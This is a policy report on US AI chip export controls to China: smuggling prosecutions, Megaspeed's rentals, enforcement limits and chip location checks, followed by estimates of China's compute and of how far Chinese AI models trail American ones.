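| Hao Global, Texas | H100, H200 | at least $160 million, including attempts | Company and owner pleaded guilty in October 2025; two other men deny related charges |
| Janford Realtor, Florida | A100, H100, H200 | $3.89 million in payments from China | Four people charged in November 2025 |
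| Supermicro defendants, New York | H200, B200 | $2.5 billion in purchases, of which about $510 million diverted in three weeks | One guilty plea; one defendant awaiting trial; two at large |
| Earthmade Computer, California | A100, H100, two gaming cards | more than $300 million | Owner charged in October 2026 |

The Hao Global case is the best established because the defendants admitted it. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Alan Hao Hsu and his company pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities between October 2024 and May 2025. They and others had falsified shipping papers to hide what the goods were and where they were going. More than $50 million came by wire transfer from China. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison, with sentencing set for February 2026.

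Prosecutors charged two more men in the same investigation. They allege that Fanyue Gong's workers removed Nvidia's labels from chips in American warehouses and replaced them with labels from a fake company, "SANDKYAN". Benlin Yuan, who ran the American subsidiary of a large Beijing IT company, allegedly discussed giving officials false information about the customer. The Wire China reported that both men pleaded not guilty. It also reported that the Justice Department announced the case on the day the government decided to allow sales of the H200. Many of the smuggled chips were H200s.

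The Florida case is small. The defendants allegedly used Janford Realtor, a company that never sold any property, to buy Nvidia chips and send them to China through Malaysia and Thailand. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), 400 A100s reached China between October 2024 and January 2025. Agents stopped two other shipments, one of ten supercomputers containing H100s and one of 50 H200s. The 400 A100s have a combined total processing performance (TPP) of about 2 million, a sixth of what a foreign data centre may now rent to Chinese customers without a licence.

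A much larger case involves Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a major American maker of AI servers. In March 2026 prosecutors charged its co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw; the general manager of its Taiwan office, Ruei-Tsang Chang; and a contractor, Ting-Wei Sun, with conspiring to divert American-assembled servers to China (Justice Department, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*). Fortune (2026) reported that the servers held H200s and B200s and allegedly travelled through an unnamed Southeast Asian company. Prosecutors have not accused Supermicro itself.

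Prosecutors specifically say that about $510 million worth of servers in the case went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. The $2.5 billion figure often given in news reports covers all the server purchases involved in 2024 and 2025, according to Converge Digest. The defendants allegedly prepared thousands of "dummy" servers to deceive inspectors after the real ones had left.

Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and conspiracy to smuggle goods (China Economic Review, *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China*, 2026). Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). Sun's plea is strong evidence that a scheme existed, but it does not prove what Liaw knew or did.

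The newest large case began on 1 October 2026, when agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a Californian server business. In *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), the Justice Department accuses Lui of using false paperwork and third countries to send servers to China. An FBI official said Lui had allegedly sold to the Chinese government, which would be more serious than selling to commercial buyers. In *5G CATS*, Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026) identify the business as Earthmade Computer and the route as Malaysia and Singapore. They also mention an August 2025 case in which prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals living near Los Angeles with shipping Nvidia chips through the same two countries for almost three years.

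The shipments and attempts in the table add up to a little under $1 billion, counting only $510 million for the Supermicro case. Defendants have admitted guilt for only part of that total. In most of these schemes, the alleged shipping went on for many months before anyone was arrested.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that Alice Huang ran until 2025, rents out computing power. Its case has become the most important test of the controls because it involves disputed ownership, a Chinese customer renting chips and, since December 2026, an allegation of smuggling.

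McGuire, drawing on reporting by the New York Times, traces Megaspeed's rise to November 2023. Three weeks after BIS extended the controls to Chinese-headquartered companies worldwide, a holding company belonging to Alice Huang transferred Megaspeed to a newly formed Singapore entity. Four days later Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It had no customers or experience of running data centres, and it ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It still won Alibaba as its main customer, raised billions of dollars and spent billions on AI chips. Sellers shipped the chips without a licence because Megaspeed was Singaporean on paper.

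If Megaspeed really was a Singapore company, it could legally buy those chips and, under the rules at the time, rent them to Alibaba. If it was a shell for a Chinese company, the sellers needed licences from the start. Either way, moving the chips into China without a licence would have been illegal.

A company that Nvidia refuses to supply can still get Nvidia chips from other customers. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but McGuire writes that Megaspeed kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers, potentially from Aivres, which had been one of Megaspeed's main suppliers.

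Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In May 2025 he had told reporters that there was no evidence of any diversion. House lawmakers had questioned him behind closed doors for more than eleven hours two days before the public Senate hearing. Both sessions followed reports that he had had a relationship with Alice Huang, whom American intelligence officials reportedly suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence.

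The written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) is more guarded. Huang says only that, as far as he believes, Nvidia never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them to China or would do so. That could be true even if many customers were diverting chips, as long as Nvidia did not believe they were. Huang also says that he did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips, never gave Alice Huang confidential information and did not think she was a spy. He says Nvidia will continue to investigate and will cooperate with the government.

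Senators asked repeatedly how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, and McGuire calls the answers "evasive and noncommittal". The hearing left open whether Nvidia had missed or ignored warning signs. Gioino (2026) reported in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* that a Republican senator was demanding the Commerce Department's letters to Nvidia, which would show what the company had been told. Mollman and Feldman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang hearing* that senators raised the possibility of subpoenaing Nvidia's board members. The committee authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

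Five days after the hearing, prosecutors connected Megaspeed to the Supermicro case. The Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) adds a Chinese citizen, Shuwei Shao, to the charges against Liaw and Chang. Prosecutors allege that Shao used his own companies to hide that he was ordering servers for Megaspeed and for customers in China, including some with ties to the Chinese military. They also say that one of those companies develops parts for Chinese missiles and radar. Shao and Chang are at large, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). If prosecutors prove the charges, they will have shown that chips bought for Megaspeed went to China, but not how many did or what Nvidia knew.

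### How many chips?

Nobody can observe all chip smuggling, so every estimate of its size depends on assumptions. In June 2025, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because they worked largely from public reports of smuggling and had to guess how much went unreported.

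In July 2025 the Financial Times estimated that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in three months, a figure Rajaraman and colleagues still cite in 2026. Its reporters relied on sales contracts, company filings and people with knowledge of the deals. The US government had restricted the H20 just before those three months, which gave buyers a special reason to look elsewhere.

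The newspaper also reported that a rack with eight B200s cost roughly $420,000 to $490,000 in China, or $52,000 to $61,000 per chip. If all the money had gone on B200s, it would have bought 16,000 to 19,000 of them. Four quarters at that rate would bring in about 65,000 to 76,000 B200s, which could do as much arithmetic as 150,000 to 170,000 H100s. That is close to the CNAS median, but the match may be partly luck, because the two figures are for different years and one of them is a minimum.

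Court papers suggest that the true total may have been higher. The Supermicro defendants allegedly diverted $510 million worth of servers, about half of the newspaper's $1 billion minimum, in about three weeks during or close to the three months it covered. If the allegation is true, the total was well above $1 billion unless the reporters had already counted some of those servers without knowing whose they were.

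Rented chips are harder to count because a rental leaves no customs record at the Chinese border, and investigators had little reason to trace a business that was legal. Megaspeed alone bought billions of dollars' worth of chips, which suggests that renting may have given Chinese developers as much compute as smuggling, or more. McGuire wants investigators to go through the records of Nvidia and all its customers to find out how many chips went to which data centres in Southeast Asia and elsewhere. That would replace much of the guesswork, since the sellers know what they shipped.

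### Why enforcement is weak

BIS had a budget of about $191 million in 2025 and a single export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia, the region through which most of the known smuggling routes run. The Trump administration has asked Congress for $450 million for the 2027 fiscal year. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, argue that even this would not fully make up for the agency's lack of resources and its outdated technology. The requested budget is less than the value of the servers that the Supermicro defendants allegedly diverted in three weeks, and it would have to cover every other product BIS controls as well as chips.

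BIS therefore depends on sellers to check their customers, and there may be several sellers between the chip designer and the final user. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia. Others buy from a server builder such as Dell or Supermicro, or from a reseller supplied by a distributor. There are only a few large distributors, but many small resellers worldwide.

The law makes each seller responsible mainly for what it knows. Nvidia and the server builders are liable for a reseller's diversion of chips only if they had "knowledge" that it intended to divert them. BIS guidance says that warning signs create a duty to ask questions and that an exporter may not "self-blind" by avoiding relevant information, but a prosecutor still has to show what the seller knew. A longer supply chain makes it easier for every company in it to know little, and a seller that asks fewer questions may sell more chips.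 Huang told the Senate that Nvidia had created the post of chief compliance officer, but that no company could stop smuggling alone. McGuire says the affair illustrates the risks of outsourcing enforcement to private companies.

Foreign resellers are liable as well, since US export rules still apply to the chips after they leave the country. BIS can fine resellers without another government's help, but for the Justice Department to try someone, that person must be arrested and usually extradited. Prosecutors also need company records held abroad, which can be hard to get.

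BIS has records of what exporters shipped, but the ordinary record-keeping rules do not require data centres to keep an inventory of the chips they hold, so an inspector who finds 5,000 chips may not know whether there should be 8,000. People may also try to deceive inspectors. In the Supermicro indictment, according to Avellar and Grunewald, the alleged replicas carried manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, and one defendant posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that the company send its representatives' credentials in advance, and that inspectors check these on arrival and test whether the equipment works.

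### What could a location check establish?

The most discussed form of location tracking, which the Chip Security Act could make compulsory, limits how far away a chip can be by timing its reply to a message. A trusted computer, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back, and the server times the round trip. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 kilometres per second, so the chip can be at most 100 kilometres away for each millisecond of the round trip. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a valid reply within 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 500 kilometres and cannot be in China. A smuggler cannot make the chip seem closer than it is, because a signal can be delayed but not sped up. A dummy server could not sign the number, because it has no key.

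A late reply shows much less. The chip may have moved, or the network may have been busy. To avoid accusing honest users, the verifier must accept replies that are slower than the fastest possible one, and a smuggler can use the extra time to pass messages between an approved site and a chip somewhere else. Rajaraman and colleagues express the distance that can be hidden in this way as

d = c × (T − T_min) / 2

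where c is the speed of light in fibre, T is the longest reply time that the verifier accepts and T_min is the fastest honest reply. A margin of 30 milliseconds hides up to 3,000 kilometres, enough to stretch from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen. With a margin of 2.6 milliseconds, the distance falls to 260 kilometres.

To get the margin that low, Rajaraman and colleagues propose building a 5G radio into the chip's package and placing a private 5G cell at every approved site. Each time the chip passed a check, it would receive a short "lease" to compute, and it would stop when the lease ran out. A chip at an approved site would still fail about one check in a thousand, so the verifier would flag a chip only after nine failures in its last thousand checks. In their simulation, this system rejected every reply that a smuggler relayed from 300 kilometres away, while ordinary 5G did so only at 2,000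 kilometres. But they simulated a single chip on an otherwise idle cell, and some parts of the design exist only on paper. The radio would also have to be built into new chips, so the system wouldn't cover those already sold.

Avellar and Grunewald favour a simpler version that could start within about a year and would use chips' existing ability to prove their identity. They rate it highly effective and less intrusive than an inspection. However, it cannot detect chips in transit or in a warehouse, where several of the alleged schemes operated. Nvidia has its own monitoring software, which Huang presented to the Senate as a way to detect smuggling. Rajaraman and colleagues object that Nvidia's fleet-management service is optional and that the operator can disable or remove it.

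Some low-technology checks might work nearly as well. For instance, BIS could ask a buyer at short notice to return a few chips with particular serial numbers, which a buyer who has sold them on cannot do. If someone has diverted a share f of the chips and BIS picks n at random, the probability of choosing at least one that is missing is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a tenth of a data centre's chips were missing, asking to see 30 chosen at random would expose the diversion about 96 per cent of the time, whatever the data centre's size. This works only if BIS has a reliable list of serial numbers to choose from. The buyer would also have to shut down machines to comply. Video inspections need fewer staff than visits, but Avellar and Grunewald warn that AI can now generate a convincing fake feed.

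None of these methods shows who is using a chip. If Alibaba rents servers in Malaysia, every chip in them will correctly report that it is in Malaysia. An exporter has to study corporate filings before the sale to detect a hidden Chinese parent. Avellar and Grunewald think software could do much of this, although it cannot monitor what happens after the sale. An auditor would have to examine how much capacity a cloud company provides to each customer to find out about rentals. Avellar and Grunewald rate such audits as only moderately effective. The remote access limit of November 2026 will be difficult to enforce without audits, because a customer can hide its ownership from a cloud company as easily as from a chip seller.

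### What do the leaks prove?

The cases are strong evidence that the controls cannot keep advanced chips from the Chinese military, since one alleged scheme moved thousands of them in three weeks. They are weaker evidence that the controls fail to limit China's total compute, because even leaky controls can make chips scarcer and more expensive.

The Financial Times found that smuggled B200 racks sold for about 50 per cent more than they cost in the United States, a smaller markup than one might expect. A buyer at that price gets two-thirds as many chips for the same money, probably without the manufacturer's support. The extra cost matters, but a rich company or an army can pay it.

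Quantity is probably the tighter limit. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia's legal sales to China, including Hong Kong, were about $17 billion, or more than $4 billion a quarter. Smuggling at $1 billion a quarter would equal about 25% of that. The annual total of $4 billion would fall between the $1 billion that Amodei thought smugglers could easily hide and the $10 billion he thought would be difficult to hide.

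One successful smuggling scheme could supply enough compute to train a leading model of 2024, if a single developer got all the chips and connected them. At about $50,000 per chip, including its share of the server, $510 million buys about 10,000 B200s. Their combined TPP exceeds that of the 16,000 H100s on which Meta trained Llama 3.1. To reach a million chips, smugglers would need about a hundred diversions of that size.

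## How much computing power do the controls keep from China?

Smuggling provides only part of Chinese companies' computing power. They also buy chips from Huawei and other Chinese makers, import the foreign chips that the rules allow, and rent chips abroad. Together these sources gave them the equivalent of about 2.8 million H100s at the end of 2025, against roughly 16 million for American cloud companies. If the United States had never restricted chip sales, Chinese companies might have had about 0.7 million more, though the figure could be anywhere from zero to two million. The shortfall has probably grown in 2026, partly because Beijing has held back American chips that BIS had approved.

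### Adding up China's chips

Researchers compare chips by converting them into H100 equivalents (H100e). They divide a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, which for most chips gives the same result as dividing the chip's TPP by the H100's. An H20 counts as 0.15 H100e and a B200 as about 2.3.

The most complete public count is ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, in which Aqib Zakaria adds up four sources:

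China's compute = domestic chips + legal imports + smuggled chips + chips used abroad

| Source | Best estimate (H100e) | Range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chips used abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

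Zakaria is most certain about legal imports, because Nvidia and AMD publish their accounts. The smuggling estimate is much less certain. Zakaria raised the median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e when prosecutors announced the Supermicro case. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median of 660,000 for all smuggling through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Rentals are the least certain, because cloud companies do not report how much they rent to Chinese customers. The post *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100e.

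Chinese official figures offer a rough check on Zakaria's estimate that the chips inside China, leaving out the rentals, total 1.8 million H100e. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao 2025) cites a total of 788 exaflops for June 2025. An exaflop is a million trillion operations per second, in this case on 16-bit numbers, and an H100 does about 990 trillion of those, so the total is about 800,000 H100e. A reader of Zakaria's article pointed to a government speech that gives 1,590 exaflops for the end of 2025. That is 1.6 million H100e if the official used the same measure, which is close to Zakaria's estimate. But it would be surprising if China had doubled its compute in six months, so the two official figures may not cover the same things.

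In ChinaTalk's companion article, Nick Corvino instead estimated how much compute China's AI models need for training and for serving users. Corvino also arrived at about 2.8 million H100e, without having seen Zakaria's number. The match is only weak confirmation, since Corvino calls the method less precise and admits that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

### Huawei, SMIC and memory

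Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of the domestic total. Zakaria counts about 600,000 of its Ascend 910B chips and 650,000 of the stronger 910C, together equal to about 700,000 H100e. Huawei's Chinese rivals have also sold many chips, but weak ones. Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, has sold about 470,000, equal to 70,500 H100e. Cambricon has sold 170,000, equal to about 44,000 H100e, and Hygon and Baidu have each sold chips equal to about 26,000 H100e.

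It isn't clear how many of Huawei's chips are Chinese-made. McGuire reports that TSMC illicitly made nearly three million Ascend dies, the pieces of silicon that carry the circuits, for Huawei in 2023 and 2024. The 910B has one die and the 910C has two, so the chips in Zakaria's count needed about 1.9 million dies. In principle, TSMC could have made all of them. McGuire thinks China's own factories may have made few or none.

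Once the Taiwanese dies run out, Huawei has to rely on those factories, mainly SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. McGuire says SMIC is stuck at the "7-nanometre" generation of chipmaking. Nvidia last used that generation for the A100, in 2020. To print finer circuits efficiently, a factory needs ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, which the Netherlands has never allowed the company to ship to China. SMIC uses an older type of machine and exposes the same layer of a chip several times. This takes longer, and each extra exposure can introduce a defect.

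SMIC does not publish its capacity for these chips or its yield, which is the share of dies that work. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that the yield on Huawei's AI chips was close to 40 per cent, up from about 20 per cent a year earlier. A wafer has room for roughly 80 dies of the Ascend's size. At a 40 per cent yield, 32 of them work, enough for sixteen 910Cs, since each 910C uses two. Making a million 910Cs in a year would take about 5,000 wafers a month at that yield, or 10,000 at the old one. SMIC also makes the processors for Huawei's phones with the same process, so the two products compete for wafers.

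In 2025, memory limited Chinese AI chip production more than wafers did. According to McGuire, the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei could obtain up to 1.5 million dies that year, enough for 750,000 of its 910C chips, but could finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips because it lacked high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The United States had restricted HBM exports in December 2024. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, reported in late November that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume. Huawei now ships its own HBM but has not named the manufacturer.

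Prices also point to a shortage. Huawei raised the price of its new Ascend 950DT card by 20 to 50 per cent within two months, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). Cambricon raised the price of its next chip by 20 to 30 per cent. AI companies worldwide are buying high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so the controls are probably not the only cause of the shortage.

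Estimates of Huawei's output vary widely. For 2025, the Commerce Department estimated 200,000 AI chips, while people who knew Huawei's plans estimated 300,000 to 400,000. McGuire's middle case is 400,000 chips in 2025, a million in 2026 and two million in 2027, and the high case is double that each year. Zakaria's figure of 1.25 million Huawei chips in about two years fits the high case better, unless Huawei made most of them in 2024. Even in the high case, the total computing power of Huawei's chips falls from about 5 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2 per cent in 2027.

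The percentage falls because Nvidia's chips are improving faster than Huawei's. Nvidia's best chip had about five times the TPP of Huawei's best at the end of 2025, and McGuire expects it to have seventeen times as much by late 2027. The two Ascend 950 models that Huawei planned for 2026 have a lower TPP than the 910C. Huawei rates them at about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, half the rate of an H100. If half of Huawei's 2026 chips are 950s and half are 910Cs, as McGuire assumes, Huawei would add about 0.6 million H100e that year in the middle case and 1.3 million in the high case.

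### Legal imports, and what Beijing let in

China's largest legal purchase was the H20. Zakaria estimates that Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million before the United States restricted the chip in April 2025. The H20 does arithmetic slowly, so these come to only 224,000 H100e. Nvidia also sold China about 116,000 H800s, which each count as one H100e, and 121,000 A800s in the year before BIS closed the interconnect loophole.

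Sales of the H200 might have completely changed how much computing power the controls keep from China, since each chip has more than six times the computing power of an H20. McGuire calculated in December 2025 that if Nvidia exported three million H200s in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could make for itself before 2028 or 2029. Nvidia and AMD applied for licences to sell about that many chips, and Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published their applications on 19 November 2026. BIS approved about a quarter of the chips, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), but far fewer have entered mainland China.

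| AI chips for China, 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Requested by Nvidia and AMD | 3.4 million |
| Approved by BIS | more than 879,000 |
| H200s stored in Hong Kong, early November | about 600,000 |
| H200s Beijing was reportedly willing to admit | fewer than 200,000 |
| H200s known to have arrived | about 10,000 each for several companies |

The last three rows come from AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), which relies on unnamed sources. Chinese officials reportedly wanted companies to use the H200s for training and run finished models on Chinese processors. By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the American licences are understood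 to allow each company up to 100,000, but most must stay outside the mainland.

In November Nvidia said it had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre products from the H200's generation in the quarter ending 25 October, but had since stopped shipping them. It did not explain why, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At $25,000 to $35,000 a chip, that would buy 70,000 to 100,000 H200s. The 600,000 in Hong Kong would be worth $15 billion or more. Either Nvidia sold most of them in earlier quarters, or the 600,000 figure is too high.

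If it is right, the chips in Hong Kong would increase mainland China's compute by about a third, and no American rule is keeping them out. Chinese companies clearly want them. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $890,000) for a server with eight H200s, three times the price a year earlier.

### Comparison with the United States

The leading chip designers had sold about 20 million H100e worldwide by the time of Zakaria's count. American cloud companies held around 16 million of them, according to the post on Chinese rentals. Epoch AI calculated that the five largest owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024.

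China's 2.8 million H100e is about a seventh of the world total and between a fifth and a sixth of what the American cloud companies have. This comparison slightly overstates the American lead, because the American total includes some chips that Chinese companies rent. If only the chips inside China count, the American companies have about nine times as much computing power.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, a single American developer, had nearly as much AI computing power at the end of 2025 as all of mainland China: the equivalent of 1.7 million H100 chips, compared with 1.8 million. OpenAI's computing power had roughly quadrupled in each of the previous two years. It used about half for research and training and the rest to serve its users.

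### What the count leaves out

H100 equivalents, like TPP, undervalue the H20 for running finished models, because the H20 has about a fifth more memory bandwidth than the H100. Measured by memory bandwidth, China's 1.5 million H20s would be worth about 1.8 million H100s, eight times their value in the table. China is therefore better equipped to serve users than the total of 2.8 million H100 equivalents suggests.

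Huawei's total probably overstates its computing power for training. DeepSeek's researchers found that a 910C does about 60 per cent of the work of an H100, although McGuire puts its TPP at 80 per cent of the H100's. Software probably explains part of the difference, since Nvidia has spent almost twenty years on the programs that help its chips run efficiently. Zakaria counts each 910C as 0.77 H100e. Counting it as 0.6 would lower Huawei's total by about 110,000 H100e.

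Large training runs also depend on the connections between chips. A company with weaker chips needs more of them for the same work, so it must build more connections and has more parts that can fail. Huawei compensates by linking many chips tightly. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 of its 910C chips, while Nvidia's comparable rack has 72 Blackwell chips. McGuire expects that Huawei could make fewer than 5,000 of these systems by 2027, compared with almost 300,000 Nvidia racks.

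Zakaria doubts that Chinese companies can use rented chips abroad for large-scale training, because of the delay in sending signals to them. A reader objected that Chinese rules on sending data out of the country are a bigger obstacle. The delay does seem to be less of a problem than Zakaria suggests, because the chips in a training run mostly exchange data with others in the same building. The developer in China only has to send the training data and instructions and collect the results.

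Electricity is the one input where China has a clear advantage. Chinese developers can often get a large power connection faster than American ones, and in some provinces they pay much less for power. But weaker chips use more electricity for the same work. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that CloudMatrix does 1.7 times as much arithmetic as the Nvidia rack and draws 3.9 times the power, so it uses 2.3 times as much electricity per operation. An operator that pays half the American price per kilowatt-hour would still spend about 15 per cent more on electricity for the same work.

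Power is also a small part of the cost. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents draw 1.9 gigawatts, or about 1.1 kilowatts each. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, running one for a year costs about $800. Two Ascend 950DT cards, which together match one H100 in arithmetic performance, cost about $74,000, so free electricity would hardly change the total cost. Plentiful power lets China run inefficient chips that an American data centre's grid connection might not be able to support, but it does not help a company that can't get the chips.

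### What would China have bought?

Chinese orders are an unreliable measure of how much computing power the controls withhold. In October 2026, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had on order more than three million RTX PRO 5500s, a graphics card that Nvidia can legally sell them, at about $11,400 each. Chinese customers had ordered more than six million in all, according to Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). But Nvidia had indicated that it could make at most three million for the whole world in 2027, and one source said that buyers might get 5 to 10 per cent of what they had ordered. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China's massive $70 billion GPU order* later put the share at about 1 per cent. Customers who expect to receive a fraction of an order also have a reason to ask for more than they need.

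The same limit applies to better chips. Nvidia has struggled to meet demand for years, so most of the chips it might have sold to China would have come out of someone else's order. It is therefore more useful to ask what share of the supply Chinese companies would have bought:

compute withheld = s × N − (legal imports + smuggled chips + chips used abroad)

Here N is all the compute that Nvidia and AMD have sold, and s is the share that Chinese companies would have bought or rented without the controls. N excludes the AI chips that Google and Amazon design, because those companies mostly keep them in their own data centres. That leaves perhaps 13 million of the 20 million H100e. The formula omits China's domestic chips on the assumption that Chinese companies would have bought just as many of them without the controls. If companies bought Huawei's chips only because they could not get Nvidia's,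 this assumption overstates the controls' effect. The formula also treats the controls on chipmaking equipment as still in place.

There are two ways to estimate s. Before the controls, according to McGuire, Nvidia earned 20 to 25 per cent of its revenue in China. By late 2025, however, American cloud companies were spending seven times as much on AI data centres as Chinese ones, which gives the Chinese an eighth of the combined total, or 12.5 per cent. With a middle value of 20 per cent and Zakaria's best estimates for the rest, the result is

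0.20 × 13 − (0.46 + 0.45 + 1.03) ≈ 0.7 million H100e

This would have given China about a quarter more compute than it had. If those chips had come from American cloud companies, their lead over China in compute would have been 4.4 to one instead of 5.6 to one.

The next table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the others at their middle values.

| Assumption | Range tried | Compute withheld (million H100e) |
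|---|---|---|
| Chinese share of Nvidia and AMD sales | 12.5 to 25 per cent | −0.3 to 1.3 |
| Chips used abroad | 1.8 to 0.6 million | −0.1 to 1.1 |
| Smuggled chips | 1.3 to 0.2 million | −0.2 to 0.9 |
| Legal imports | 570,000 to 395,000 | 0.6 to 0.7 |

A result below zero means Chinese companies already had more foreign compute than they would have bought under that assumption. The controls would then have made compute more expensive or less convenient without reducing the amount. If every assumption is set to favour the controls as much as possible, they kept about 2.1 million H100e from China, roughly equal to China's total compute under the same assumptions.

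The Chinese share matters most, and the low value for it is probably too low. McGuire argues that Chinese cloud companies spend so little because they can't buy the chips to fill their data centres. If so, they would have spent more without the controls. Nvidia's sales also suggest a higher share, since China still brought in about 13 per cent of its revenue in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, when Nvidia could sell only weakened chips there. The rentals matter almost as much. If they were close to the 9 million H100e that the post gives as an upper bound, the controls would have kept no computing power from China.

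These figures cover the period up to the end of 2025, including the first year, when Nvidia could still sell the H800. The effect in 2026 could be several times larger because Nvidia's output has grown rapidly. McGuire calculated that three million H200s would be about 9 per cent of the computing power Nvidia produced in 2026. That implies a total of about 33 million H100e, more than all the AI chips sold worldwide up to the end of 2025. Between 12.5 and 25 per cent of that total would be 4 to 8 million H100e, and Chinese companies have probably obtained much less.

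But that calculation assumes that Beijing would let Chinese companies buy freely. In 2026 BIS approved more than four times as many chips as Beijing was reportedly willing to let in. If Beijing had kept the same limit, lifting the American controls would have added little to the compute inside China that year. Beijing might have been more willing to let in Blackwell chips, which are far better than anything Huawei makes, but the United States has not offered them.

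## Has a shortage of chips held back Chinese AI?

The chip shortage has probably held Chinese AI back by a few months so far. Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, and the chip controls explain only part of that gap. The effect may be growing. In November 2026 Tencent told investors that American restrictions on compute would delay its next model, and people close to its rival Moonshot AI said the time between Moonshot's major releases could double if it lost access to the chips it rents abroad.

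### How far behind are Chinese models?

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score and uses it to measure how many months Chinese models trail American ones. For each day, it takes the best Chinese model's score and finds when the best American model last scored no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months. It was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first overtook OpenAI's GPT-4 from March 2023. As of December 2025, no Chinese model had beaten o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025.

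Epoch AI also compares models whose weights anyone can download with models that developers keep private. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are downloadable, and nearly all the leading American ones are private. According to Epoch AI, the downloadable models have been four months, or eight points, behind on average since January 2026. But it also estimates that the best models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate eight points take nearly seven months. Either the best models improved unusually fast in 2026 or four months understates the gap.

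The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US Commerce Department, found a longer delay. It put DeepSeek's V4 Pro, released in April, about eight months behind, level with OpenAI's GPT-5 (CAISI 2026). DeepSeek's own benchmark results made V4 Pro look about as good as American models only two months old, though DeepSeek conceded a gap of three to six months in its technical paper, as CFR, the think tank where McGuire works, points out. CAISI's results for V4 Pro and the newest OpenAI model of the time show that much of the difference comes from the choice of tests.

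| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (competition mathematics) | 96% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (published programming tasks) | 81% | 74% |
| PortBench (unpublished programming tasks) | 78% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, not public) | 79% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 71% | 32% |

The two models score similarly on the published mathematics, science and programming tests, but developers can practise on such tests, and the answers sometimes end up in the training data. On the last three tests, V4 Pro solved about half as many tasks as the other model. CAISI belongs to the same department as BIS, so it might have an interest in the result, but it chose its tests before it saw any scores.

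CAISI also combines the tests into a single scale on which every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 has 1,260 points and V4 Pro has 800, so the odds differ by a factor of

3^(460/200) ≈ 12.5

On a task that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

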